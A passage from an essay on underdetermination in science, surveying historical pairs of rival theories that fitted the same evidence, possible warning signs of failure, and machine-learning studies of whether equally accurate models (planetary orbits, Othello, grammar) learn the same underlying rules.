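so it has at least a 0.825 chance of being true. These figures depend heavily on k. If k is 0.3, the two minimum chances fall to 0.1 and 0.325, and if k is 0.4 or more, the formula says nothing useful.

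Florian Boge objected in 2020 that the success of other theories in a field is a poor reason to expect a new one to succeed. Even if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece were fairly successful, we would not trust a new one just because she also talked about the weather. He adds that general relativity once had many rivals, and that we would have expected them to succeed too if we had judged by the earlier successes of physics.

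Nyström replies that if we know nothing else about a theory, we should treat it as a random pick from its field. Each result then changes our estimate of how often theories in that field succeed. Suppose we think this rate is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. A new theory then has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the higher rate becomes three times as likely as the lower one, and the chance for the next theory rises to 50%. If it fails, the chance for the next one falls to 33%. On this view, it was reasonable to expect the rivals of general relativity to do well, even though they did not.

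This answers Boge's logical objection, but scientists nearly always know something else about a new theory, often that it disagrees with older theories only under untested conditions. The field's past successes may then be a poor guide to whether the theory will succeed under those conditions.

Boge's other objection concerns theories that contradict each other. If a field has five groups of theories and no two groups can both be true, he argues, a theory picked from the field has at most a 0.2 chance of being true, which conflicts with the minimum of 0.3 in the example above. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but points out that the assumption about k may be wrong. Here k would have to be at least 0.25, which means that false theories succeed fairly often.

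Data-equivalent rivals raise the same problem, because when two conflicting theories both fit the evidence, at least one of them is successful but false. If every successful theory in a field had one such rival, at most half of them could be true, whatever the field's record. A defender of the no-miracles argument can count only predictions of new phenomena as successes, since a false rival is less likely to get those right. But choosing a value for k still requires knowing how often false rivals do as well as true theories, so Dawid and Hartmann's formula cannot replace a count of rivals.

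### Sixteen pairs that came apart

We have no proper count, so we must rely on individual cases. The table below lists twelve pairs already described, plus the two theories of the universe and three other disputes.

John Dalton thought that a particle of water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen, or HO. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. This fits HO if an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and H₂O equally well if it weighs 16 times as much. Chemists needed the atomic weights to work out the formula, and vice versa. Norton describes how this problem took them over half a century to solve. Stanislao Cannizzaro settled the weights by combining gas densities with the amounts of heat needed to warm different elements.

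Cathode rays stream from the negative terminal of a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. Philipp Lenard thought they were waves in the ether, while J. J. Thomson thought they were charged particles. In 1897 Thomson showed that electric fields bend the rays, as magnetic fields do. Norton explains that a uniform magnetic field would change the ether by the same amount everywhere, so it would not bend a wave.

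Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when the magnetism of rocks on land and on the sea floor convinced them.

| Rivals | Both fitted the evidence from | Came apart | Gap in years | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's | 1543 | 1610 | 67 | The telescope |
| Tycho's system and Copernicus's | 1588 | 1729 | 141 | More precise star positions |
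| Newton's gravity and Einstein's | 1687 | 1859 | 172 | Precise records of Mercury's transits |
| Light as Newton's particles and as waves | about 1700 | 1818–1850 | about 120–150 | Fresnel's calculations, then a way to compare the speeds of light in air and water |
| Water as HO and as H₂O | 1808 | about 1860 | about 50 | Gas densities combined with heat measurements |
| Instant action at a distance and Maxwell's field | 1873 | 1888 | 15 | Very fast electrical oscillations |
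| Cathode rays as waves and as particles | about 1880 | 1897 | about 17 | A better vacuum |
| Hall's exponent and Newton's law with unseen matter | 1894 | 1903 | 9 | A better theory of the Moon's motion |
| Abraham's rigid electron and Lorentz's contracting one | 1904 | from 1908 | 4 or more | Better measurements of fast electrons |
| Fixed and drifting continents | 1912 | 1960s | about 50 | The magnetism of rocks |
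| Energy conserved only on average and photons | 1924 | 1925 | 1 | Detectors that could time single collisions |
| Local hidden variables and quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1972 | 37 | Bell's theorem |
| Steady state and big bang | 1948 | 1965–1989 | 17–41 | Radiation from the early universe |
| Genes and smoking as explanations of smokers' lung cancer | 1950s | by 2017 | about 60 | Records of thousands of identical twins |
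| Fixed and shifting Phillips curves | late 1960s | early 1970s | a few | Lasting inflation |
| Hormones that protect the heart and users who were healthier anyway | by 1998 | 2002 | 4 or more | A large randomized trial |

The gaps range from one year to 172, with a median of roughly 30, but several depend on debatable dates. Nobody had thought of Einstein's theory in 1687 or 1859. If we start counting in 1915, when he completed it, the gap disappears, because the evidence from Mercury already favoured it. Most scientists had rejected the genetic explanation of lung cancer decades before the twin study. "Local hidden variables" covers a class of possible theories rather than a single rival.

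These sixteen pairs are not a random sample. Historians tend to write about disputes that ended clearly, and they pay more attention to long arguments than to those that one experiment settled within months. Eleven of the pairs come from physics and astronomy. To get a base rate, someone would have to list disputes that were open in a past year, for example from the review articles of 1900, without looking at how they ended, and then find out what happened to each.

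### Counting the pairs that have not come apart

A base rate also has to include pairs that evidence has not separated. Nine of the best-known are in the next table.

| Rivals | Since | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-centre circle and epicycle for the Sun | 2nd century BC or earlier | Same positions; astronomers dropped both |
| Newton's universe at rest and in motion | 1687 | Same predictions |
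| Lorentz's completed ether theory and special relativity | 1905 | Same predictions |
| Newton's gravity as a force and as curvature | 1920s | Same predictions; perhaps one theory |
| Delayed fields and Wheeler and Feynman's direct action | 1949 | Same motions if matter absorbs all the light |
| Standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory | 1952 | Same predictions, though one group disputes this |
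| Shorter and longer looped universes | 1977 | No observer could tell them apart |
| Dark matter and modified gravity | 1983 | Different predictions; evidence favours dark matter |
| Constant and changing dark energy | 1998 | Different predictions; evidence inconclusive |

The rivals were later told apart in 16 of the 25 pairs in the two tables, or 64%. Leaving out the seven pairs whose predictions are the same or nearly so raises the share to 16 of 18, or 89%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Neither figure is an estimate for science as a whole, because neither table is a random sample. Even the second table is skewed, since philosophers have searched hard for theories that agree on everything.

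Which rivals we should count depends on the question. To estimate how often evidence can settle a choice between theories, we should include rivals that make exactly the same predictions, but leave out pairs that are only two wordings of one theory. To estimate how long scientists usually have to wait for that evidence, we should include only rivals whose predictions differ.

Open disputes also need care, because recent ones have had less time to end. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose we follow ten pairs of rival theories. In six pairs, new evidence distinguishes between the rivals between 20 and 50 years after they first fit the same evidence. Two pairs are still unresolved after 80 years, and two are unresolved but only 20 years old. The share resolved within 50 years would be 60% if we counted the two young pairs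 as failures, and 100% if we ignored all the unresolved pairs. The best estimate is six out of eight, or 75%, because we haven't observed the two young pairs beyond 20 years.

A count of rivals can be limited by class of experiment as well as by time. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) counts rivals relative to an "experimental horizon", a specified class of experiments. For example, two theories of particle physics may differ only at energies that no present accelerator can reach. That pair should not count as a failure of experiments to decide until physicists build an accelerator that can reach those energies.

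Pairs of theories that differ over whether a particle has no mass or very little are harder to classify. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) notes that evidence has settled some of these cases, including the neutrino, which physicists now know has mass. Experiments have only set an upper limit on the photon's mass, and if that mass is exactly zero, they can never do more than lower the limit. A count should therefore list such pairs separately and give the current experimental limit.

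## What warning signs were there beforehand?

Even a reliable base rate would not have told an astronomer in 1850 whether Newton's theory of gravity was one of the theories that would fail. For that, the astronomer would have needed a sign that was already visible and that appears more often with theories that fail than with theories that last. How much a sign matters depends on the ratio of those two frequencies:

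odds of failure with the sign = odds before × (share of failing theories that show it) / (share of lasting theories that show it)

Suppose half of a group of theories will fail. If a warning sign appears in 40% of the theories that will fail and 10% of the rest, a theory that shows it has an 80% chance of failing. If the sign instead appears in 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, the chance is only 53%.

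Nobody has measured these shares for any warning sign, but we can look at individual cases for hits (the sign was there and later evidence went against the theory), misses (the theory failed without the sign) and false alarms (the sign was there and the theory held up).

### A small anomaly that will not go away

Scientists can recognise a warning sign by checking whether a discrepancy between theory and observation exceeds its margin of error and survives new data and better calculations. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was many times its probable error and remained when Newcomb added later transits.

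The same checks would have raised false alarms about Newton's theory of gravity in the 1740s, when Clairaut had stopped his calculation of the Moon's motion too early, and again over the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had seen Neptune. They would also have missed some failures. Theories of instant action at a distance explained the main electrical experiments until Hertz did his, and the observational studies of hormones and heart disease gave no obvious hint of what the large trial would find.

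The most instructive false alarm comes from beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus changes into another kind and emits an electron. Other kinds of radioactivity showed that nuclei have definite energies, so every beta decay of one substance should release the same amount of energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons came out with a wide range of energies. Some physicists, including Lise Meitner, thought the electrons all started with the same energy and lost part of it leaving the atom.

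Charles Ellis and William Wooster realised that they could test this by measuring heat, because a thick-walled container would absorb both the energy the electrons lost and the energy they kept. *The Prehistory of the Neutrino* (Franklin, 2018) quotes their 1925 prediction for radium E, a form of bismuth. The heat should be 0.8 to 1.0 million electronvolts per atom if every decay released the same energy, but about 0.3 million, the electrons' average energy, if they left the nucleus with different energies. In 1927 they measured 0.35 ± 0.04 million, so more than half of the energy expected from equal decays was missing. Meitner repeated the experiment, got the same result and told Ellis that she did not understand it.

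Niels Bohr was ready to conclude that energy is conserved only on average in beta decay. He had proposed the same thing for light in 1924, and an experiment had refuted it within a year. But in 1932 he still saw "no argument, either empirical or theoretical, for upholding the energy principle" in such decays. Wolfgang Pauli had instead suggested, in a letter in December 1930, that an unknown neutral particle leaves the nucleus with each electron, carries off the rest of the energy and passes straight through the container.

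Pauli called his proposal of a new particle a "desperate remedy". According to Brown, in *The idea of the neutrino*, most physicists then believed that matter consisted only of protons and electrons, and they would have accepted almost any other explanation before a new particle. Pauli saw that measurements of the most energetic electrons could test his view against Bohr's. If energy is conserved in every decay, as Pauli held, no electron can carry more than the total energy released, so the range of energies should end sharply. If it is conserved only on average, as Bohr suggested, there should be a few electrons at ever higher energies.

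In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott argued that the range does end sharply. Enrico Fermi then built a successful theory of beta decay around Pauli's particle, which he called the neutrino. *Neutrinos and the Standard Model* quotes Bohr's later statement that the grounds for serious doubt about the conservation laws were "now largely removed". Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos at a nuclear reactor in 1956, as *Perspectives in High-Energy Physics* recounts.

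The anomaly in beta decay was much larger than the one in Mercury's orbit and survived every check, yet energy conservation, the law Bohr doubted, was correct. Physicists had wrongly assumed that the nucleus emitted nothing except the electron. A lasting anomaly is good evidence of an error somewhere, but weak evidence that the main theory is at fault.

### A coincidence that a rival explains

Sometimes a theory fits the facts only because its supporters assume a coincidence. The historian of physics Michel Janssen describes how scientists respond with "common-origin inferences". They trace a striking coincidence to a single origin, and count that origin's ability to explain the coincidence as evidence that it is real. *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2025) gives the example of all the lights in a city going out at the same moment. People infer a power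 failure, because it would be very unlikely for everyone to switch off their lights at once.

One of Janssen's examples concerns mass. In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass mᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If gravity has strength g, a falling body obeys mᵢa = m_g g, so its acceleration is

a = (m_g/mᵢ)g

All bodies fall at the same rate only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for all of them, and nothing in Newton's laws requires that. In an electric field, by contrast, an electron accelerates about 1,836 times as much as a proton, although their charges are equal in size. Worden and Overduin (2022), in *Einstein's Happiest Moment*, call the equality of the two masses one of the strangest facts in physics.

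Newton knew about the coincidence. In a passage reprinted by The Net Advance of Physics, he describes testing it with pendulums of gold, silver, lead, glass, sand, salt and other materials. A pendulum of length L swings back and forth in a time of 2π√(mᵢL/m_g g), where mᵢ is its inertial mass and m_g its gravitational mass. If the ratio m_g/mᵢ were 1% higher for gold than for lead, the gold pendulum would take about 0.5% less time. He found no difference. *MICROSCOPE mission* (2022) reports a satellite experiment that compared titanium and platinum alloys and found no difference to within a few parts in 10¹⁵. If the difference were one part in 10¹⁵, two bodies that had fallen 5 metres would be about three proton widths apart.

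Einstein explained the equality of inertial and gravitational mass by linking gravity to acceleration. Suppose a rocket accelerates far from any planet and someone on board lets go of a hammer and a feather. The floor reaches both at the same moment, whatever their masses, and to the people on board they appear to fall. If gravity works in the same way, inertial and gravitational mass are one property, which Einstein says in *Relativity* can show itself as inertia or as weight. In his *King's College Lecture*, printed in the Einstein Papers, he said that general relativity owed its origin mainly to this equality.

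Physicists could see from 1687 that Newton's theory treated it as a coincidence that all bodies fall alike, but no rival theory explained it until Einstein's work more than two centuries later. A theory that explained the coincidence would not necessarily make different predictions from Newton's. The version of Newton's theory that treats gravity as curvature also explains it, and still gives the same wrong orbit for Mercury.

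Ptolemy's astronomy also depended on a coincidence. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the radius of the epicycle always had to point in roughly the same direction as the line from the Earth to the Sun. Ptolemy assumed this for each planet, while Copernicus could explain all three cases by the Earth's motion. Geologists who believed in fixed continents had similar difficulty explaining the matching fossils and rocks on different continents, which continental drift explained.

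Common-origin inferences can also fail. In the phlogiston theory, metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry replaced this theory, even though it treated metals as separate elements and left their resemblance unexplained. Norton says the inference failed because it relied on the false belief that a substance inherits the properties of its ingredients. Table salt, for example, consists of sodium, which explodes in water, and chlorine, a poisonous gas, but it has neither property.

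Pauli made a mistake of this kind too. Physicists thought that a nitrogen nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each of these 21 particles has spin ½, and an odd number of halves cannot add up to a whole number, yet the measured spin was 1. Pauli proposed that the nucleus also held his neutral particles, so that one new kind of particle would explain both the spin and the missing energy. The nucleus actually contains seven protons and seven neutrons (Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932), and the neutrino is a separate particle that forms only at the moment of decay.

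Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, object that Janssen supports his account with only a few cases and gives no base rate. They think a common origin makes a hypothesis worth pursuing but does not justify believing it. Norton reports that Janssen now sees these inferences more as incentives to explore further. This weaker claim fits the record better, including the case of Lorentz's ether theory. That theory relied on a coincidence that Einstein explained, but no experiment has distinguished it from Einstein's theory.

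### Constants or parts added to save the fit

Scientists can recognise this sign by asking whether a theory's supporters chose an addition to fit the same facts it explains, and whether anything else supports the addition. Hall's exponent would have failed this check in 1894, and so would Vulcan once astronomers could not confirm the sightings.

But some additions that looked equally suspicious turned out to be right. Copernicus's supporters assumed that the stars were enormously far away to explain why nobody could detect parallax. The neutrino looked even more suspicious, because Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that nobody would ever be able to see one, according to *Neutrino Astrophysics*. Someone who distrusted all additions would have sided with Bohr, whose explanation did not need a new particle. Theories can also fail without showing this sign. Newton's formula for kinetic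 energy has no constant to adjust, and it fails at high speed.

Ptolemy's epicycles are a popular example of added parts. Enough of them can imitate almost any repeating path, which is one reason people say that nothing could have refuted his system before the telescope. Carman, in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, calls this claim a bit of a cliché and asks in what sense it is true. The general idea of circles moving on circles is very hard to refute, but a particular model with fixed sizes and speeds is easier to prove wrong because it gives a definite position for every night.

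Later tests on other evidence distinguished the good additions from the bad ones. The Moon's motion ruled out Hall's exponent, while parallax confirmed that the stars were distant. An addition is therefore a reason to look for another test, but it provides little evidence about the result.

### Evidence from a narrow range, or without intervention

The easiest warning sign to recognise is a difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and those in which scientists want to use the theory. They can check for it by listing the speeds, distances, materials and populations the evidence covers, and noting whether anyone set the conditions from outside. Physicists in 1850 could have said that they had tested Newton's formula for energy only at a tiny fraction of the speed of light. Doctors in the 1990s knew that women in the observational studies had chosen whether to take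 hormones. Phillips had fitted his curve to data from a period when people had little reason to expect lasting inflation. The limits of electrical experiments with closed circuits were less obvious, and physicists understood them only after Helmholtz had compared the formulas.

All of these would count as hits, but many theories that last also show the sign. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came mainly from observation, and the conclusion was right. Physicists developed quantum mechanics to explain light and atoms, and it still gave the right predictions for entangled electrons 1.3 kilometres apart.

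Nearly every theory has been tested in only a small part of the conditions to which it could apply, so limited testing is a weak warning sign, like the one in the earlier example that appears in 90% of failing theories and 80% of lasting ones. It is more useful for predicting where a theory might fail than whether it will.

### Rivals that already disagree

One warning sign is that two theories fit all the existing data but make different predictions about something nobody has measured. Scientists find these differences by calculating what each theory implies for a possible experiment. Examples include the speed of light in water and the heat from radium E. Ellis and Wooster wrote down both possible results for radium E two years before they published their measurement.

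A known difference in predictions shows that evidence could separate two rival theories, but not which one will fail or how soon. Copernicus's and Tycho's systems differed on stellar parallax from the start, but astronomers took 250 years to measure it. Nobody can see such a difference until someone has thought of both theories and calculated what they predict. In 1850 nobody could compare Newton's predictions with Einstein's. From 1935 to 1964, physicists had quantum mechanics and the idea of local hidden variables, but did not know that the two led to different predictions.

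An apparent disagreement between theories can also turn out not to be real. That happened with the charged-condenser jolt in Lorentz's 1904 theory, and critics say it also happened with the Twente group's challenge to Bohm's theory.

Even so, this is probably the most useful of the five signs, because the calculation that reveals it also identifies the experiment to do.

### Do successful new predictions make a theory safe?

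Many philosophers think that a theory's successful new predictions are a sign of safety, and *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai, 2021) states the no-miracles argument in terms of such predictions. A common refinement is that only the parts of the theory that produced those predictions need to be approximately true.

Carman and Díez (2015), in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, present Ptolemy's astronomy as a counterexample. They argue that it made several successful new predictions from assumptions that later theories do not seem to have kept, even approximately. They leave a full assessment of its implications for the argument to later work.

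A model with the Earth at the centre can get something right that it was not built to fit, such as when Mars looks brightest. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards against the stars, and an astronomer can choose the size of its epicycle to reproduce this motion. The same epicycle brings Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of the backward movement, so the planet should look brightest then, and it does.

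A defender of the argument can reply that this success came from a part of Ptolemy's model that survived. For any one planet, he got the relative sizes of the two circles roughly right, and modern astronomy also places Mars closest to the Earth at that time. The reply works for brightness, but the defender would have to make it separately for each prediction. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) examines this kind of defence for the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to Kepler's.

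Astronomers who had to rely on the Ptolemaic model in 1600 could not have known which parts of it would survive. Its successes with Mars gave no warning that it was wrong about the phases of Venus.

Tulodziecki gives the example of cholera, which many experts in the mid-nineteenth century thought came from miasmas, harmful vapours from rotting matter. Their theory correctly predicted that the air near swamps and open sewers would contain more organic material. The statistician William Farr also found a formula for how cholera deaths fell with elevation, and confirmed it on further data. The epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir was still impressed by the fit in 1961.

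Farr's formula eventually failed. Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, but low ground near rivers tended to have both dirtier drinking water and more rotting matter, so his figures fitted either explanation. Successful new predictions are much stronger evidence that a theory will work in similar conditions than that it has identified the right cause.

### Simplicity, unity and hindsight

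When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler, explains more or unifies more facts. Philosophers call these qualities theoretical virtues. If true theories had them more often than false ones, a theory's lack of them would be another warning sign.

Tulodziecki argues that theoretical virtues, such as explanatory power, cannot settle serious disputes because the rivals all have some. The miasma theory could explain why cholera was worse in hot weather and in crowded, badly ventilated places, and why quarantines failed. It also fit well with the chemistry of the time. John Snow's theory that cholera spread through water explained other facts. Leading experts agreed that explanatory power mattered but disagreed about which theory had more.

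Scientists also have no agreed way to rank virtues or add them up. In the debate over continental drift, moving continents agreed with the magnetism of rocks, while fixed continents seemed to agree better with several other geological theories. Some geologists distrusted the magnetic evidence so much that they called the people who studied it "paleomagicians". The theory that "everything is caused by fairies" is simple and unified, so simplicity alone is easy to achieve.

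Snow's theory explained far more in the 1890s than in the 1840s, because scientists had gathered new evidence and developed new methods. Anyone who judges it in hindsight by its later form will think that Snow's opponents overlooked an obviously better theory. Tulodziecki concludes that virtues can guide research and help scientists exclude ideas that contribute nothing to the science, but rarely settle which theory is better while experts still disagree.

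The cholera debate shows that a false theory can have impressive virtues, but virtues could still be more common among true theories. Looking only at famous disputes would miss much of any such difference, because experts tend to ignore theories without virtues. Measuring it would require scoring a large sample of theories, including ones that experts quickly rejected, using only what people knew at the time.

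### How the five signs performed

The table groups the cases by warning sign. For rival theories that already disagreed, a hit means later evidence distinguished between them, and a false alarm means the disagreement disappeared or critics showed good reason to doubt it.

| Sign | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting anomaly | Mercury's orbit | Instant action at a distance; hormones and the heart | The Moon's apogee; Uranus; beta decay |
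| Coincidence that a rival explains | Ptolemy's epicycles; fixed continents; Newton's two masses | Hormones and the heart; the fixed Phillips curve | Lavoisier's metals; Lorentz's ether |
| Added constants or parts | Hall's exponent; Vulcan | Newton's energy formula | Very distant stars; Neptune; the neutrino |
| Narrow evidence or no intervention | Newton's energy formula; instant action at a distance; hormones and the heart; the fixed Phillips curve; Farr's formula | None found | Smoking and lung cancer; quantum mechanics over long distances |
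| Rivals that already disagree | Light in water; Copernicus and Tycho; Bohr and Pauli | Newton and Einstein before 1915; local hidden variables before 1964 | Lorentz's 1904 theory; Bohm's theory at Twente |

The table's 33 entries come from only about 20 episodes. Newton's theory of gravity (including its failure over Mercury), the hormone studies and beta decay supply a third of them. No sign has more than five hits, and most of the cases come from physics and astronomy. The signs also came from these same well-known histories, so the table cannot show how well the signs would work on new cases, and dividing hits by false alarms would not give a meaningful success rate.

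## Do learned models that predict equally well learn the same thing?

Machine-learning researchers can retrain a network on the same data and change only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the order in which it receives the examples. They then check whether the resulting models agree about cases the data did not cover. Historians can't run a comparable test on astronomy to see whether other people would have drawn a different theory from the same observations.

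*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared models that differed only in their random seed, on tasks involving images, medical scans, language and health records. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data but kept back for testing. The models scored alike on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which each check one kind of behaviour, such as performance on noisy images or on one group of patients.

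In a more familiar kind of failure, a model relies on a feature that helps prediction in the training data but not under new conditions. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any well-trained model would have used the ink, because it would have predicted the diagnoses in the training data less well without it. In an underspecified case, a model that works under the new conditions would fit the training data just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for stress tests on which models trained from some random seeds did well and others did badly, and found them in every field they tried.

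These models are data-equivalent, to use the term applied to scientific theories. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models can also give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two models might approve the same loan, one because of the applicant's income and the other because of the address. They would disagree only on applicants whose income and address supported different decisions.

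### One set of sentences, two rules of grammar

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn English statements into questions. "The bird can sing" becomes "Can the bird sing?" A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause. The two rules agree on simple sentences but not on "The bird that can sing has flown":

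- Moving the first verb gives "Can the bird that sing has flown?"
- Moving the main verb gives "Has the bird that can sing flown?"

Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models in each setting, changing only the seed, and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, which means they always moved the main verb. Some scored 0% because they always followed the other rule. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

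The training data also contained statements that hinted at one rule or the other. Models were more likely to learn the main-verb rule when more hints favored it, but with some random seeds they learned the first-verb rule even when every hint favored the main-verb rule. Similarly, models of the same size trained on sums with up to 35 digits often fell into two groups, one that could add 40-digit numbers and one that mostly could not.

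### Ten million solar systems

The researchers in these grammar tests knew both rules in advance. It is harder to find out what a single accurate model has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tried to do this with a model that predicts the motion of planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions.

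The model's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planets wouldn't move.

At least two accounts fit such data. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so each one followed an exact ellipse, as Kepler described. A model could predict the next position by continuing the ellipse or by working out the star's pull, as Newton did. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test whether a model leans towards a particular account. It has five steps:

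1. Choose a world model to test for and define its state, meaning everything that determines what happens next. For Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the correct output is a simple function of the state. For the planets there were 100 datasets of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
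4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their outputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar outputs, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Many functions fit a hundred examples, so a copy's outputs on new inputs depend heavily on its inductive bias. The orbit model did poorly, because its copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

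Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the star's pull, using 9,000 systems with one planet each. They had a program search for a short formula to fit each of five samples of the model's predictions. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
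| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas makes physical sense, and three of them leave out distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions, so the method can work. It is safer to conclude that the fine-tuned model had not learned any one simple law than that it had learned five different laws of gravity, because a search for short formulas may fit different errors in each sample if a model's predictions are inaccurate.

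The team also gave a version of this task to three leading language models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, but didn't say that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor, although their training text included a lot of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

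### Wrong boards that allow the right moves

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and the discs already on the board determine which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. Each network's top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time.

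Here the state is the board, and two lists of moves either lead to the same board or do not. The probe therefore needs only yes-or-no outputs and two scores. For any two lists, let A be the share of fine-tuned copies that give both the same answer. Then

- score for respecting the state = average of A over pairs that lead to the same board
- score for distinguishing states = 1 − average of A over pairs that lead to different boards

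Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always output "yes" would get a perfect first score and fail the second. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second.

To see what the networks had learned instead, the team fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had discs of the wrong colour or in the wrong place, yet many allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Consistent with this, the transformer's probe score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when two boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five types of network showed such a gap. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, and naming a legal next move requires no other information about the board.

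Low scores on this probe should be interpreted cautiously. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, better overall than the one trained on 20 million games. But when both learned to tell which colour had more discs on the board, the Othello-trained model was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores do better on new tasks of this kind. They report three correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between these scores and accuracy, without a plus or minus sign. All three are negative when recalculated from the published scores, so across the ten networks a higher combined probe score went with lower accuracy. The probe shows that the networks group boards by their legal moves, but a low score does not mean that a network has learned little about the board.

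### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the orbit model's failure and traced it to three design choices.

One was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and treated every bin as a separate word. Two neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn from the data that they are close together. It had only partly done so. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's internal codes for the bins, the best linear formula had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. In simpler experiments with waves, they found

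1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network plain numbers instead of bins. But each predicted position became an input for the next prediction, so small errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

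The third choice was how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. A network limited to two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force. With more positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. If x and y are the planet's coordinates measured from the star and r is its distance, every point on the orbit satisfies

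r = p − ax − by

where p, a and b are fixed numbers for that orbit. Three positions are enough to find them, and further positions help to average out errors.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and measured how well a linear formula could estimate each kind of quantity from the networks' internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
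|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same kind of data produced a model closer to Newton's or one closer to Kepler's, depending on a setting the engineer chose. The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the Kepler-like model. Yet Kepler's ellipses are exact only if planets do not pull on each other, and real planets do. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

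Their result also depended on already knowing Newton's laws. Someone who didn't know them would have had no reason to limit the network to two positions or to look for forces inside it. The simulations were simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues as well, because every star had the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would not determine the next one, and the network would need at least three.

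### Did the fine-tuning cause the failure?

The inductive bias probe changes the model it tests. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this can destroy the knowledge researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula that estimates the force from the network's internal activity. The table compares this method with others on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training data.

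| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
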